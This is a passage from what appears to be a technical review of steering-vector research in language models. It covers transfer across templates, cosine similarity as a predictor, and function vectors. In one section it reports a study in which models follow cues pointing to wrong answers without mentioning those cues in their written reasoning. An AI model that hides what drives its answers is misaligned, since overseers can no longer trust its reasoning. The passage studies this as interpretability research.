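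Although the seven types of vector steered about equally well, they pointed in quite different directions. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling error can't explain this, because two vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine similarity above 0.99 when each came from 200 or more examples. Part of the difference may come from the token position. Braun and colleagues recorded the state at the answer letter when the prompt had an appended answer, and at the last token of the prompt when it didn't. They also used a single format for all test questions, so the experiment does not test whether the same vector works across different formats.

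Two properties of the fitting data predicted which datasets would be steerable: how closely the differences for individual questions align with their average, and the separation d′ of the two classes along the mean difference. Braun (2026) extends this work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. Another possible cause is that a dataset mixes several distinct behaviours, which would scatter the individual differences even if each behaviour had its own direction. Tan and colleagues suggest this explanation for some of their unsteerable datasets.

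### Vectors that fail at home and work elsewhere

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026) tests transfer with newer models and longer outputs. The models were given multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The steering vector is the model's mean state during reasoning that mentions the cue minus its mean state during reasoning that does not.

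The vectors worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. With the professor cue, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions, by 10 points on the reasoning tasks in BBH and by 6 points on the science questions in GPQA. On MMLU, steering made the model choose the suggested answer only slightly more often, in 35% of cases instead of 32%, but the share of those answers that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

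Nguyen and colleagues then extracted vectors with each of four cues and tested them on all four, and did the same with the three datasets. The size of the effect depended mainly on the cue or dataset they tested a vector on, and hardly at all on the one they extracted it from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU had no clear positive effect on their own datasets but increased mentions of the cue on GPQA.

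This seems to conflict with the word-task finding that a vector's performance in the setting it was extracted from predicts its performance in other settings. Both results can hold if performance in the original setting depends on both the vector and how easily that setting responds to steering. Qwen's MMLU vector may contain a useful direction that has little effect on MMLU itself. A filter like the one used for function vectors would discard it, so failing such a filter doesn't prove that a vector is bad.

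However, the evidence for transfer between cues is limited. Each setting has only 129 to 165 test questions, so the 6-point gain on GPQA is a net change of 8 to 10 answers, and samples this small can't reveal moderate differences between vectors. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would also be useful. If almost any disturbance made the model more likely to mention the cue on some datasets than on others, the results would also depend on where the vector was applied and not on where it came from.

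### Cosine as a predictor of transfer

A high cosine between the vectors from two templates does not guarantee that each vector will work in the other template, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model's answer depends only on the first of three numbers in the hidden state. The vectors (1, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 0) have a cosine of 0.995, but the second has no effect. The vectors (1, 3.6, 0) and (1, 0, 3.6) steer equally well, although their cosine is only 0.07, the lowest value that Braun and colleagues found. A vector's effect depends on how much of it lies along the part of the state that the model uses, which could be a small fraction of the vector's length.

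Function vectors also show only a weak correlation between cosine and transfer accuracy, ranging from −0.20 to 0.13 across the six models. In a regression that already includes the task, adding the cosine explains at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation. A preliminary study had reported a correlation of −0.572, which would suggest that more similar vectors transfer worse, but this correlation disappeared with the full set of tasks. A single task, such as spelling words backwards, could produce such a result. One axis captures 80% of the variance among its eight template vectors, on average over the models, which is more than for any other task, yet these vectors hardly work in most models.

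The correlations include tasks that failed the gate. In base Llama, the strongest negative within-task correlation, −0.51, comes from one of the three failed tasks, where accuracy is so low that its variation is mostly noise. Leaving out these three raises the average within-task correlation from 0.007 to 0.064, still close to zero.

The cosine may still be useful, for two reasons. First, each pair of templates apparently enters the calculation once for every tested layer, 16 or 21 times depending on the model. Two vectors from a late layer may be very similar but be applied too late to change the answer, and including such pairs would hide a relation that exists at the best layer. Second, raw accuracy is the wrong quantity to predict because it depends partly on how hard the task is. The angle between two vectors should instead affect how much of the target template's own steering effect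 a transferred vector keeps.

The same problem affects the paper's count of pairs with a cosine above 0.80 and a transfer accuracy below 0.40, which it reports at rates of 35% to 78%. Three of the nine tasks that base Llama passed average less than 0.40 even with the template's own vector, so many of their pairs count as failures even though transfer didn't lower their accuracy. For four of the models, the paper also lists more of these failures than pairs with a cosine above 0.80, which is impossible under its definition.

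Tan and colleagues used a more suitable measure, the effect of a transferred vector divided by the effect of the target prompt's own vector. They left out prompts whose own vector had very little effect, since dividing by such a small number would mostly produce noise. They did not correlate this measure with the cosine directly, but they compared both with how differently the unsteered model behaved under the two prompts. Larger differences in behaviour went with poorer transfer (rank correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen) and, more strongly, with lower cosines (−0.63 and −0.86).

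Nguyen and colleagues found no consistent relation either. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four cue vectors had cosines of 0.49–0.82 with one another, compared with about 0 for random directions. But the BBH vector worked on other datasets without aligning with their vectors, and Qwen's dataset vectors were moderately aligned although most of them had little effect. The BBH vector came from an early layer, and directions change between layers, so its low cosine may have little to do with wording or content. For now, the only reliable way to find out whether a vector steers under a new wording is to test it on that wording.

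### Task vectors and category directions

A function vector and a continent direction are both mean differences, and an interaction with the template can change either. But a function vector for capitals represents what the question asks for, while the difference between the African and Asian means represents a property of the country. For example, "What is the capital of Kenya?" and "What continent is Kenya in?" ask for different things about the same country. In the additive model, what the question asks for belongs to the template part, which cancels out of a difference between continents. Successful transfer of function vectors is therefore not direct evidence that continent directions transfer.

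The two kinds of vector also have to do different things to the output. The vector for capitals should lead to "Nairobi" for Kenya and "Paris" for France, so it can't just favour a particular word. When *Steerable but Not Decodable* compared function vectors with the model's stored vocabulary vectors, the best matches were mostly unrelated word fragments, even for vectors with an accuracy above 0.90. A vector from the African to the Asian mean, by contrast, should push every African country towards the same answer. In the last layers it may do so by favouring "Asia" and related words, as the test with adjectives suggested.

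Function vectors therefore depend on later layers to compute the answer. For capitals in base Llama, the best layer was on average between the sixth and seventh of 32. The remaining layers may turn somewhat different vectors into the same request. This could make function vectors less sensitive to a change in wording than a continent difference added near the end. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

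The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that steering can work when the answer can't be read from the hidden states. For capitals in base Llama, one template's vector produced the correct answer 88% of the time. But when the researchers applied the output step to the hidden states after steering, the correct answer was among the top ten words in less than 8% of cases at every layer. At the last layer, this method gives the model's prediction of the next token. If that layer was included, the two figures are compatible only if the steering score also counted answers that came after the first token, which is possible because the model could write up to five tokens. The gap may therefore reflect differences in scoring as well as in how the model represents the answer.

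The templates also leave it unclear what transferred. Every template names its task, as in "The plural of X is", so the model can identify the task from the prompt alone. The five solved examples show the task, but they also show that the answer is one word and follows immediately. A function vector that carried only this information about the answer format could raise accuracy under all eight templates without representing plurals. The experiment didn't test this possibility because it moved vectors only between templates for the same task. One test would be to add the antonym vector to a prompt about plurals. If the model then gave more correct plurals, much of the vector's effect would come from the answer format.
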